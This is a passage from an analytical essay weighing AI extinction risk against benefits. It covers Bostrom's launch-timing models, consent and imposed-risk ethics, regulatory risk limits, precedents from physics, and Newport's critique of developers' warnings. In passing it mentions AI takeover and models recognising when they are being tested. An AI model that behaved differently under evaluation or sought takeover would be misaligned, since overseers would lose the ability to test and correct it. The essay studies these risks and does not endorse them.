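| AI would prevent all deaths; ten future generations also count | 0.07 |
| AI would prevent a tenth of deaths; ten future generations also count | 0.007 |

The last two rows assume that each future generation is as large as the present population and loses nothing from a year's delay. Someone who gives future people less weight can still get a much lower threshold. If all future people together matter as much as everyone alive today, the first figure halves to about 0.38.

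Counting years of life instead of deaths can also lower the threshold, because most people who die are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the first figure would fall to about 0.19. It would not fall if AI stopped ageing, because everyone who survived would then have centuries to lose.

### Bostrom's model

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

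(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom's limits, like Jones's, are so high because AI could lengthen lives, not because it could raise incomes.

He then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the danger. In the model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, and the risk from AI falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile while it removes more risk than it costs in deaths that a successful launch would have prevented. The best time to launch is when the extinction risk has fallen to

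*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after it, and *k* is how fast safety research reduces the risk. The table gives some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
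| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

If safety research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits make sense when research moves at a moderate speed and the starting risk is high.

The main weakness is Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5%, which is more than three times the actual 0.75%. He gets it by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average. That would be correct if people had the same chance of dying at every age, but most people die old and the world's population is fairly young. Far fewer people would therefore die during a delay in the near future than the model implies.

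Putting 0.75% into his formula changes the 8-month wait in the table to about 11 years. With a starting risk of 10% that falls by 10% a year, the answer changes from launching now to waiting nearly five years. These waits are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged. The correction matters less if safety research is fast, lengthening the wait from 2.6 years to about 4.4. Still, using the model to argue that only a very short delay can help people now alive relies partly on a death rate that is too high.

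In Bostrom's calculations, a 3% discount rate lengthens the 8-month wait to 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch now. If people value each additional year of life less than the one before, the wait is 1.1 years.

In a more detailed version of Bostrom's model, safety research speeds up once researchers have the actual system to study. He assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching this stage quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using the system widely.

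The remaining danger can be large even after the best possible wait. If the risk starts at 20% or more and falls by 10% a year, launching at that point still carries roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, assuming a 3% discount rate and that people value each extra year of life less than the one before. Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes this sound like a hard medical decision and leaves out whatever makes everyone's death worse than the same number of separate deaths.

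People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom therefore thinks that the best delay is shorter if the worst-off get priority. Someone who believes that about 70 years is a full life and that further years add little would favor a longer delay. Bostrom rejects that belief because people mainly dislike the illness and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work into secret military projects. He does not recommend a particular policy.

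### Objections to counting only people now alive

In the version of the paper on his website, Bostrom wrote that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the copy on LessWrong, he called this only "plausible". "Plausible" is easier to defend, since nobody has shown that superintelligence would stop ageing.

Readers there also criticized the decision to leave out future people. One objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he does not accept the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but wanted to work out its implications because it may be part of a better view. He added that people who would delay AI for their children's sake might also want it sooner for their parents' sake.

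Another reader pointed out that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a small chance of immortality. Bostrom's first formula does imply this. Suppose that in 1900 someone had offered humanity a 5% chance of living for 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction. The expected lifespan would have been 70 years, more than the 40 the average person might otherwise have had, so by this formula people should have accepted. Nearly everyone born since would probably never have existed. It is hard to believe they would have been right to accept, which is a good reason to think the person-affecting view leaves something out.

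A third reader defended Bostrom's approach by arguing that most people care mainly about themselves and their existing family and friends, as falling birth rates suggest. That may be true, but people who care mainly about the living can also care somewhat about future generations, and the table of thresholds shows that a modest concern for them can make a large difference.

Haggstrom went further in *full speed ahead*, reading Bostrom as arguing for faster AI development and calling that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His criticism overlooks some of Bostrom's qualifications, including the late pause, but it is a fair response to the advice to get there quickly.

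One LessWrong critic predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration and forget its assumptions. Within days, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised it in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), writing in the heading that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". He did mention that slowing down might make sense at the very end, though he called it risky.

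### Whether faster growth could lower the total risk

There is also an argument for speed that gives full weight to future people. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster growth can improve humanity's chance of long-term survival even if it makes the near future more dangerous. They reason that stagnation is also dangerous, because people already have weapons that could destroy civilisation.

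Bostrom summarises an early version of the argument, which Aschenbrenner published in 2020. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not enough wealth to spend heavily on preventing that. As in Jones's model, people value survival more as they get richer, so they give up a larger share of their income for safety. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, so faster growth gets humanity through the dangerous period sooner.

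For example, suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and that the dangerous period will last 100 years. The total risk is about 9.5%. If faster growth shortens the period to 50 years, the total falls to 4.9%. Even if growth also raises the yearly risk to 0.15%, the total is only 7.2%.

The argument holds only if extra consumption loses its value fast enough that rich societies choose safety, their spending on safety works, and countries cooperate even though each would prefer the others to pay. In the later version by Aschenbrenner and Trammell, as Growiec and Prettner describe it, humanity can avoid eventual extinction only if the share of output that people consume shrinks towards zero fast enough. People could still get richer if the economy grew faster than that share shrank, but almost all output would eventually go to safety.

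This argument fits superintelligence poorly. Faster growth helps with dangers that threaten humanity every year it stays vulnerable, because it shortens that period. But much of the feared risk from superintelligence comes once, when people launch it, and launching it sooner leaves less time to make it safe. In the example, if faster growth came from an AI with a one-off 10% chance of killing everyone, the total risk would rise from 9.5% to 14.4%. The AI would reduce the total risk only if its own risk were below about 4.9%. Growiec and Prettner add that if an AI took over before anyone understood the danger from growth, and nobody could correct its goals, it might never make the sacrifices for safety that the argument relies on.

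Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that covers extinction risk from both AI and other causes. If the aim is long-term survival, people should wait as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of launching AI successfully by a larger percentage than the yearly extinction risk from other causes. If the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best wait is about 22 years. That 0.1% is higher than Growiec and Prettner's estimates suggest.

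## Consent, precaution and limits on imposed risk

Jones and Bostrom both assume that a large enough benefit can make up for some chance of everyone dying. Many critics of the AI companies reject this because they think it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent. These critics therefore consider even a careful calculation of a break-even risk to be a mistake.

Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, as saying that about six people were determining the future of eight billion "without their consent". According to Harris, the leaders of the top AI companies see a 20% chance of humanity being wiped out and are willing to take that bet.

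Harris's figure is less certain than his complaint that nobody consented to the risk. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, made a similar claim to NDTV, saying that the chief executives of five companies put the chance of extinction between 10% and 50% if they succeed in building superintelligence. Only Amodei and Musk have publicly given percentages in that range, and neither clearly limited his to extinction. Harris and Russell may know more from private conversations. But the complaint does not depend on their figures, because nobody has consented to a 1% risk either.

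### Roulette and a bus

In February 2026 Russell said that governments were guilty of a "total dereliction of duty" if they let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being, according to The Straits Times' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Bengio has also called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports. One bullet in a six-chamber revolver gives about a 17% chance of death. That is within Hinton's range of 10–20%, so the comparison roughly fits for people who share his view. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, which is equivalent to one bullet in more than 10,000 chambers.

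Critics compare developing superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom answers that everyone now alive will die anyway without it. His answer works for someone risking only his own life, but it doesn't address Russell's objection that companies are imposing the risk on other people. Even if a gamble with a stranger's life could cure both his illness and yours, you would still need his consent.

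Hinton tells a story about deciding not to take a bus in Peru. Another traveller might reasonably have boarded it, because people may take risks with their own lives that they may not take with other people's. Nobody can opt out of the risk from superintelligence, so a farmer who has never used a computer would face the same chance of extinction as Hubinger.

This is also a problem for the break-even calculations. The workers whose wages economists use to value a statistical life agreed to the risk and received the money. Their wages show how much people must be paid to accept a small danger, not how much would entitle someone else to impose it on them. Similarly, being willing to sell your house for $500,000 doesn't entitle a stranger to take it and leave you the money.

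Bengio has more recently said that humanity has become a guinea pig in a large experiment, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 requires that subjects of medical experiments agree freely and be able to leave. People who have never heard of the AI experiment can do neither, even though it could kill them.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states the strictest conclusion in its title. Developers who believe their own warnings would find this accusation hard to answer, but it would work badly as a rule for governments because it depends on what the maker thinks. Hubinger's employer would have to stop, while a company whose staff had never considered the question could continue. Developers would soon learn to keep their estimates private. A workable rule would have to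 rely on a judgement of the danger by someone other than the developer.

The word "could" also covers too much. Almost any research on dangerous viruses could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe, but some of it produces vaccines. Unless the rule accounts for how likely the disaster is, it forbids work that makes people safer.

### When imposing a risk is fair

A ban on imposing any risk without consent would rule out much of ordinary life. Every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who have not agreed to it, and road accidents in Britain kill about one person in 40,000 each year. Power stations also endanger their neighbours. If one person's refusal were enough to close the roads, ambulances could not use them either.

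It would also be impossible to get everyone's consent to delay superintelligence. Someone dying of a disease it might cure has not agreed to wait. The two cases are not quite equal, since a company that causes extinction kills people who would otherwise have lived, while a company that decides not to build something does not attack anyone. But a government that forbids a treatment interferes with the patient, so it owes her a justification too.

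In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, Sven Ove Hansson (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. Others may override it only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving roughly passes this test, because drivers endanger one another and all get to use the roads. Hansson's rule requires each person to gain from the arrangement, even when the total benefit exceeds the total harm.

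Superintelligence meets part of Hansson's condition, since extinction would kill developers and shareholders along with everyone else. But if most of the money went to a few owners, other people would carry the same risk for almost none of the gain. Even if the gains were shared equally, a gamble that might appeal to an 80-year-old with heart disease could leave a healthy child worse off. To meet the condition, developers would need at least a credible plan for sharing the gains and a risk low enough that the child also benefits.

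The people exposed should also have some say in the system. Hansson has stressed elsewhere the value of asking who makes the decision, who bears the risk and who gets the benefit. When these are the same people, there is little to object to. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) describes a case in which they were different people. Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It judged the model too dangerous to release and gave access to chosen partners, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix the flaws. No regulator had advance notice, and unauthorised users later gained access.

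Anthropic's plan may well have been sensible, since publishing the flaws at once would have helped criminals. But the people who depended on the software had no say in whether anyone should build such a model, or in which companies should get protection first. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, ask why companies that gain from moving first should make such decisions.

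Elected governments usually accept risks on the public's behalf. They approve power stations without a public vote on each one, and people who object have some recourse through courts and later elections. This approach has two weaknesses for AI. A vote in the United States cannot authorise a risk to people in India, and voters and their leaders may not know what they are accepting. Russell told NDTV, in *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that President Trump believes the whole story about AI's risks is a hoax. If Russell is right about Trump's view, a decision by Trump's government to allow development can't be treated as informed acceptance of a 10% risk.

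In September 2026, Bengio told the United Nations Security Council that everyone should make the decisions that affect everyone. He proposed that no company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to satisfy independent experts before training and before release (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). An agreement among governments would fall short of the consent of eight billion people, but the same is true of treaties on nuclear weapons.

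### What the public says it wants

Polls can show whether developers have any grounds for assuming that the public consents to the risk, though respondents can't consent for anyone else. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

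The institute's own position is a reason for some caution, and "proven safe and controllable" is an easy condition to support when the question leaves out its downsides. We also can't tell from the answer how much risk people would accept. One respondent may want the chance of disaster below one in a million, while another may accept 1%.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with America's technological position, surveyed 3,128 American adults. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Because the first option combined safety with data security, some people who chose it may have been thinking about their personal data. Still, the margin makes it hard to claim that the American public has tacitly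 approved a race to develop AI.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement, signed by Hinton, Bengio and Russell among others, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Someone who believes that every person must consent to the risk would find public buy-in too weak a condition, because a majority could still risk the lives of the minority.

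### Limits on industrial risk

Regulators have had to decide how much risk a company may impose on people who have not agreed to it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It would normally tolerate an industrial activity that exposes a member of the public to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and it treats a chance of 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth.

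The HSE's figures partly reflect consent. The upper limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public. Workers know something about the danger, get paid for it and can at least in principle leave. On this approach, a developer's staff might accept a larger risk than the company could impose on everyone else, but the company cannot confine a risk of extinction to its staff.

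A 10% chance of extinction over a decade, spread evenly, gives each person about a 1% risk of death a year. That is roughly 100 times the HSE's upper limit for the public and 10,000 times its lower limit. The table gives the same comparison for other estimates. LeCun did not state a period, so his row assumes a century.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | Compared with 1 in 10,000 | Compared with 1 in a million |
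|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: above 10% in ten years | Above 1 in 100 | More than 100 times | More than 10,000 times |
| AI researchers in 2023: median of 5% in a century, including severe disempowerment | About 1 in 2,000 | 5 times | 500 times |
| Superforecasters: median of 0.38% by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 | Half | 50 times |
| LeCun: below 0.01%, if over a century | Below 1 in a million | Less than a hundredth | Below the limit |

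Even at the researchers' median estimate, AI would therefore be a risk that the HSE would not normally tolerate. At the superforecasters' figure, it would be tolerable only if developers were doing everything reasonable to reduce the risk. At LeCun's, little further action would be needed. The argument over probabilities still matters, but rules about imposed risk set a much lower limit than most of the break-even calculations do.

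A defender of AI could argue that the HSE's limits should be higher for a technology that might double everyone's income or cure cancer, because the HSE did not write them with such large benefits in mind. Doctors offer some treatments that kill far more than 1 in 10,000 patients. But those patients are seriously ill, learn the odds and decide for themselves, and critics say people exposed to AI's risks are not in that position.

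Another reason to be stricter is that an individual limit ignores how many people die together. The HSE therefore has a separate limit for large accidents, and regards one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. At exactly 50 deaths, that amounts to one expected death every hundred years. Keeping the same expected number for eight billion deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year. This comparison has limited weight, because the HSE set its limit for a single industrial site, not for something that might benefit the whole world, but it does suggest that 1 in 10,000 is a lenient limit for extinction.

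American proposals also use fifty deaths as a threshold. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* accuses Anthropic of backing a draft bill under which AI could kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, or do $1 billion of damage, before regulators stepped in. That is a hostile reading, since California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk, and a company that caused 49 deaths would still have to answer for them under ordinary law. A better criticism is that the threshold, as Zeteo describes it, specifies the size of a disaster but sets no limit on its likelihood, whereas the HSE specifies both.

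#### Who has to show that the limit is met

Engineers can estimate a factory's yearly risk from the failure rates of its valves and tanks. Nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence. In nuclear power, the lack of a reliable number counts against the operator, who does not get permission to start a reactor without a safety case.

Russell wants the same approach for AI. Asked about Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI development, he told NDTV that driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour is little better than doing so at 60. He would let developers proceed only after they had demonstrated that a system had the necessary safety properties, as aircraft makers and drug companies must.

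It is unclear what evidence of safety a developer could offer. Aircraft engineers have decades of crash records and can test a wing until it breaks. Developers cannot safely test a superintelligence to failure, because the failure could be a takeover of the world, and Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when someone is testing them. With present methods, a requirement to demonstrate a yearly risk below one in a million would in effect be a ban. A developer who objects that the standard is impossible to meet is admitting that nobody can show the product to be safe. Russell could accept a ban, since he argues that developers should not be allowed to proceed until they know how to meet the conditions.

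Bengio would add licences and compulsory liability insurance. Insurance would require a company with money at stake to judge the danger, and it could make developers more careful about smaller disasters. But Anthropic has said that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Insurance can't price the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to claim.

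### How scientists handled earlier fears of extinction

The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not ask the public about the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, because the project was secret. But they did treat a very small chance of it as enough reason to stop. Arthur Compton, who ran part of the project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have abandoned the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Hans Bethe denied that anyone had found such a probability, saying the calculations had shown ignition to be impossible.

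Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. They concluded that a runaway reaction was very unlikely at any temperature, but that the problem deserved more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental data. Their caution was reasonable. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that released 15 megatons instead of the expected yield of about six, because they had overlooked how one ingredient would behave. That mistake concerned a different calculation, but it shows that able physicists with a well-tested theory could be badly wrong about a new weapon.

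A similar fear arose in 1999, shortly before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started a particle collider that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz used evidence of this kind to put the chance of disaster below 1 in 50 million.

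Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, argued in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone was too high. With six billion people alive at the time, that risk amounted to 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory could get approval for an experiment expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with existing radiation rules, the yearly risk could be no higher than about one in a quadrillion (a million billion), even if future generations were ignored.

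Kent was criticising an upper limit on the risk. The real chance may well be zero, because the physicists also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not form. Reviewers for CERN, the European laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider, made a similar case in 2008, reporting that cosmic rays hitting Earth alone had already produced the equivalent of at least 100,000 of the collider's planned research programmes.

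*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, describes a further problem with very small probabilities like these. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments contains a serious mistake. The possibility of a mistake then matters far more than the one in a billion. If the argument is mistaken, the disaster may still be unlikely, but the argument offers less reassurance than it seemed to. This is a reason to be wary of LeCun's 0.01% unless it rests on several independent arguments.

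Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors have proposed capping the risk from AI at 0.001% a century. Spread evenly, this is one in ten million a year, a tenth of the level the HSE considers broadly acceptable. Hubinger's estimate is about 100,000 times as high, and more than 30,000 times the chance at which Compton said he would have stopped.

These precedents support the critics, though less than the ratios suggest. Physicists could easily insist on a tiny risk because they could point to a known law or to billions of years of cosmic rays. If AI developers had to show that their risk was as small, they could not proceed at all, and the world would lose whatever benefits superintelligence might have brought. Still, the scientists who worked on the wartime atomic bomb and on the colliders thought they should rule out a chance of killing everyone before they went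 ahead.

### Precaution and its costs

The precautionary principle generalizes this attitude. Kyler (2026), in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, applies to AI a version that scientists and campaigners wrote at a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin. Under that version, people should take precautions against a threat to health or the environment even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor take the opposite view and put the burden on whoever wants to restrict AI.

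Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, gave the best-known objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that, taken literally, the principle forbids every option, including the precautions themselves. Strict testing of new drugs protects patients from harmful ones, but some patients die waiting for a good one. If regulators must guard against every possible harm, they can neither approve a drug nor delay it. A ban on superintelligence could likewise deprive people of a cure or a defence against a pandemic.

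In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein still defended a narrower version of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In some such cases, it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. The worst outcome of building superintelligence is that everyone dies. If the worst outcome of waiting is that people go on falling ill and dying as they do now, waiting is the maximin choice.

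People who followed maximin everywhere would make absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone who lives in New York and must choose between a tedious job there and a much better one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job he has to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin he should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed conditions under which the rule is reasonable. Following John Rawls, he limited it to cases in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and risk an unacceptable outcome if they are not cautious. He added that the bad outcome must be a realistic possibility, so that people don't reorganise their lives around far-fetched threats.

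Extinction is clearly unacceptable, which meets one of Gardiner's conditions, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that nobody has a reliable probability for it, which would meet another. They could still say that the danger is not realistic enough. AI most plausibly fails the condition that people care little about the gains they would give up. A comfortable American might not care much about being twice as rich, but a poor family would, and so would someone with a fatal illness. Maximin therefore suits decisions about extra income in rich countries better than decisions about medicine.

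Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, gives no answer if waiting could end as badly as building superintelligence. A nuclear war or an engineered plague might conceivably kill everyone while people wait, and superintelligence might have prevented it. Choosing between the options then means asking which is more likely to lead to extinction. The RAND researchers doubted that nuclear war could kill everyone, so the two risks probably differ greatly, but maximin was supposed to avoid such judgements about probability.

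A better argument for caution is that people can reverse a delay but not an extinction. If a government pauses development for five years and the danger turns out to be small, it can lift the pause, though five years of benefits will have been lost, along with the lives they would have saved. Sunstein compares this kind of precaution to buying an option, because people give up something now so that they can choose later, when they know more. The delay is worthwhile only if they use the time to learn.

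Many precautions are much less burdensome than a pause. The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction* is sceptical of Hubinger's figure but argues that "rejecting the prediction does not require rejecting the precaution". It calls for outsiders to be able to test a system, withdraw its access and stop it. Those measures would be useful against fraud and cyberattacks even if superintelligence never arrived, but they would not settle whether anyone should build it.

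### Pascal's mugging

A common objection is that worry about extinction can justify anything, because the stakes are so large that even a tiny probability outweighs every other concern. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky coined in 2007. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until the reward, multiplied by the tiny probability Pascal gives to his telling the truth, is worth more than the wallet. Anyone who maximises expected value then seems obliged to hand the wallet over.

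The comparison has some force if the chance of extinction is one in a billion. With eight billion people alive, that is eight expected deaths, which would justify a modest safety programme. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years at today's population, about 100 million billion people might live in that time, and the expected loss rises to 100 million lives. Preventing a one-in-a-billion risk then looks more important than curing malaria. Nearly all of the expected loss comes from counting future people, and someone could use the same reasoning to defend any project with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity, including building superintelligence.

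At a 10% chance of extinction, the expected loss is 800 million people now alive, which is ample reason to worry even for someone who cares nothing about distant generations. Fortune (2025) quotes Bengio as saying that even a 1% chance is "not acceptable", and 1% is still far above the tiny probabilities in Pascal's mugging. People insure their houses against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in any given year. Even a 0.01% chance, the upper end of LeCun's estimate, means 800,000 expected deaths.

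Some philosophers would avoid the mugging by treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 had about that chance of dying within the next day and did not worry about it. But small risks add up. Someone who ignored a separate 1-in-10,000 chance of death every day would have about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year. Buffon's cut-off would also treat only the lowest published estimates of AI risk as zero.

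A sceptic who calls the 10% figure invented, and says the truth might be one in a billion, would need to know a great deal to justify a number that small. Hinton told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was even as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

The charge of Pascal's mugging is more plausible against particular actions than against concern about the total risk. One researcher's career might lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion, have no effect, or accidentally raise it. Like Gowers, she has to ask how much difference her own work would make, however dangerous AI is.

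## Why developers keep building what they warn about

Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill everyone above 10%, and he still works for a company that builds it. Three months before he gave that figure, Cal Newport argued in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* (*New York Times*, June 2026) that nobody could defend warning of such a danger while building AI. He called this "doom trolling" and said companies should either stop building dangerous systems or stop issuing warnings they do not act on.

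### Newport's dilemma

Newport considers two explanations for the warnings. The companies may believe that their products have a real chance of wrecking the economy or wiping out the species. In that case, he argues, they must stop at once and lobby to make their rivals stop too. Or they may not believe it and be frightening millions of people for money. He calls both "monstrous". He asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames, but that it couldn't stop making them because automotive technology was inevitable.

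His immediate target was a report in which Anthropic warned that AI might soon design its own successors. Anthropic wrote that slowing down would be right "if it were possible". It also suggested that Anthropic would have to keep up as long as the least cautious developers were going at full speed.

If the risk is real, keeping quiet about it is the worse way to resolve the dilemma, because a company that kept building in silence would endanger people just as much, and they would know less about it. Newport would rather companies explain whom their products are for and take full responsibility for any harm. He also wants the government to assess models before release, whether or not the companies agree.

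The dilemma leaves out people who believe the warnings and think their own work makes disaster less likely. Ford could end those fires by no longer making a faulty truck, but if Anthropic stopped making AI models, the danger from OpenAI's and Google's models would remain and might grow. Newport rejects this argument, saying that nobody gains the right to do wrong because someone else might.

He also treats each company as if everyone in it had the same motives. An alignment researcher can sincerely believe a warning that a colleague finds useful for selling shares.

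### Whether the warnings are marketing

Newport suggests that companies may give insincere warnings to make their technology look powerful before they sell shares, to attract engineers who worry about AI, or to encourage rules that keep out competitors.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls the biggest initial share sale in history. Marcus accepts that some companies sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, but says venture capitalists invest billions more each time somebody says so. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic presented the share sale itself as a step towards reducing AI's risks.

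The length of Anthropic's list of risk factors is weaker evidence of salesmanship than it looks, and it doesn't establish sincerity either. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

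The history counts against the claim that warnings of extinction are marketing, because if fear helped sell AI, the people with the most AI to sell should have been spreading it. Legg and Altman warned about extinction in 2011 and 2015, before either had an AI product to sell. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (late 2024) found that the heads of the richest technology companies mostly dismissed the danger. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped" in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and in November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct.

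That evidence is two years old, and Altman has since started warning again. The early statements make it unlikely that anyone invented the fear to help sell shares, but they can't explain why a company repeats it in the year of a share sale.

Newport's suspicion is partly right about recruiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. A reputation for caution is therefore worth money, though a company can still deserve it.

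The evidence that AI companies use fear to get regulation is mixed. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed Senate Bill 1047, a Californian bill to impose binding safety rules, which the governor vetoed. If they had wanted to use fear to get regulation, they would have had less reason to oppose the bill, unless they disliked its particular rules. The case against Anthropic is stronger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused it in 2025 of using fear to get rules written for its own benefit. A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October 2026. The Chinese edition of a UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including on whether federal rules would override state laws.

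Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a similar complaint about the law Amodei proposed in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that rules only for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". However, a law that applies only to frontier developers puts its costs on Anthropic and spares most of its small competitors. It would protect Anthropic mainly from companies about to reach the frontier, and Amodei would let a regulator decide where the frontier begins. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok adds that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, and that business loses power over an issue as the public starts to care about it.

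Warning about AI can also hurt the people and companies that do it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. Forlini (2026) counts this in his favour in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, because nobody can say he stood to gain from the listing. In June the Trump administration put Anthropic's newest models on an export-control list, citing national security, and the company had to disable access for a time. Newport sees this as the government calling a bluff. The restriction also gave Anthropic a reason not to issue warnings in future.

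The evidence suggests that many insiders are sincere and that their employers have profited from the warnings anyway. But the insiders' sincerity doesn't rebut Newport's argument that people who believe the warnings are the ones who must stop building AI.
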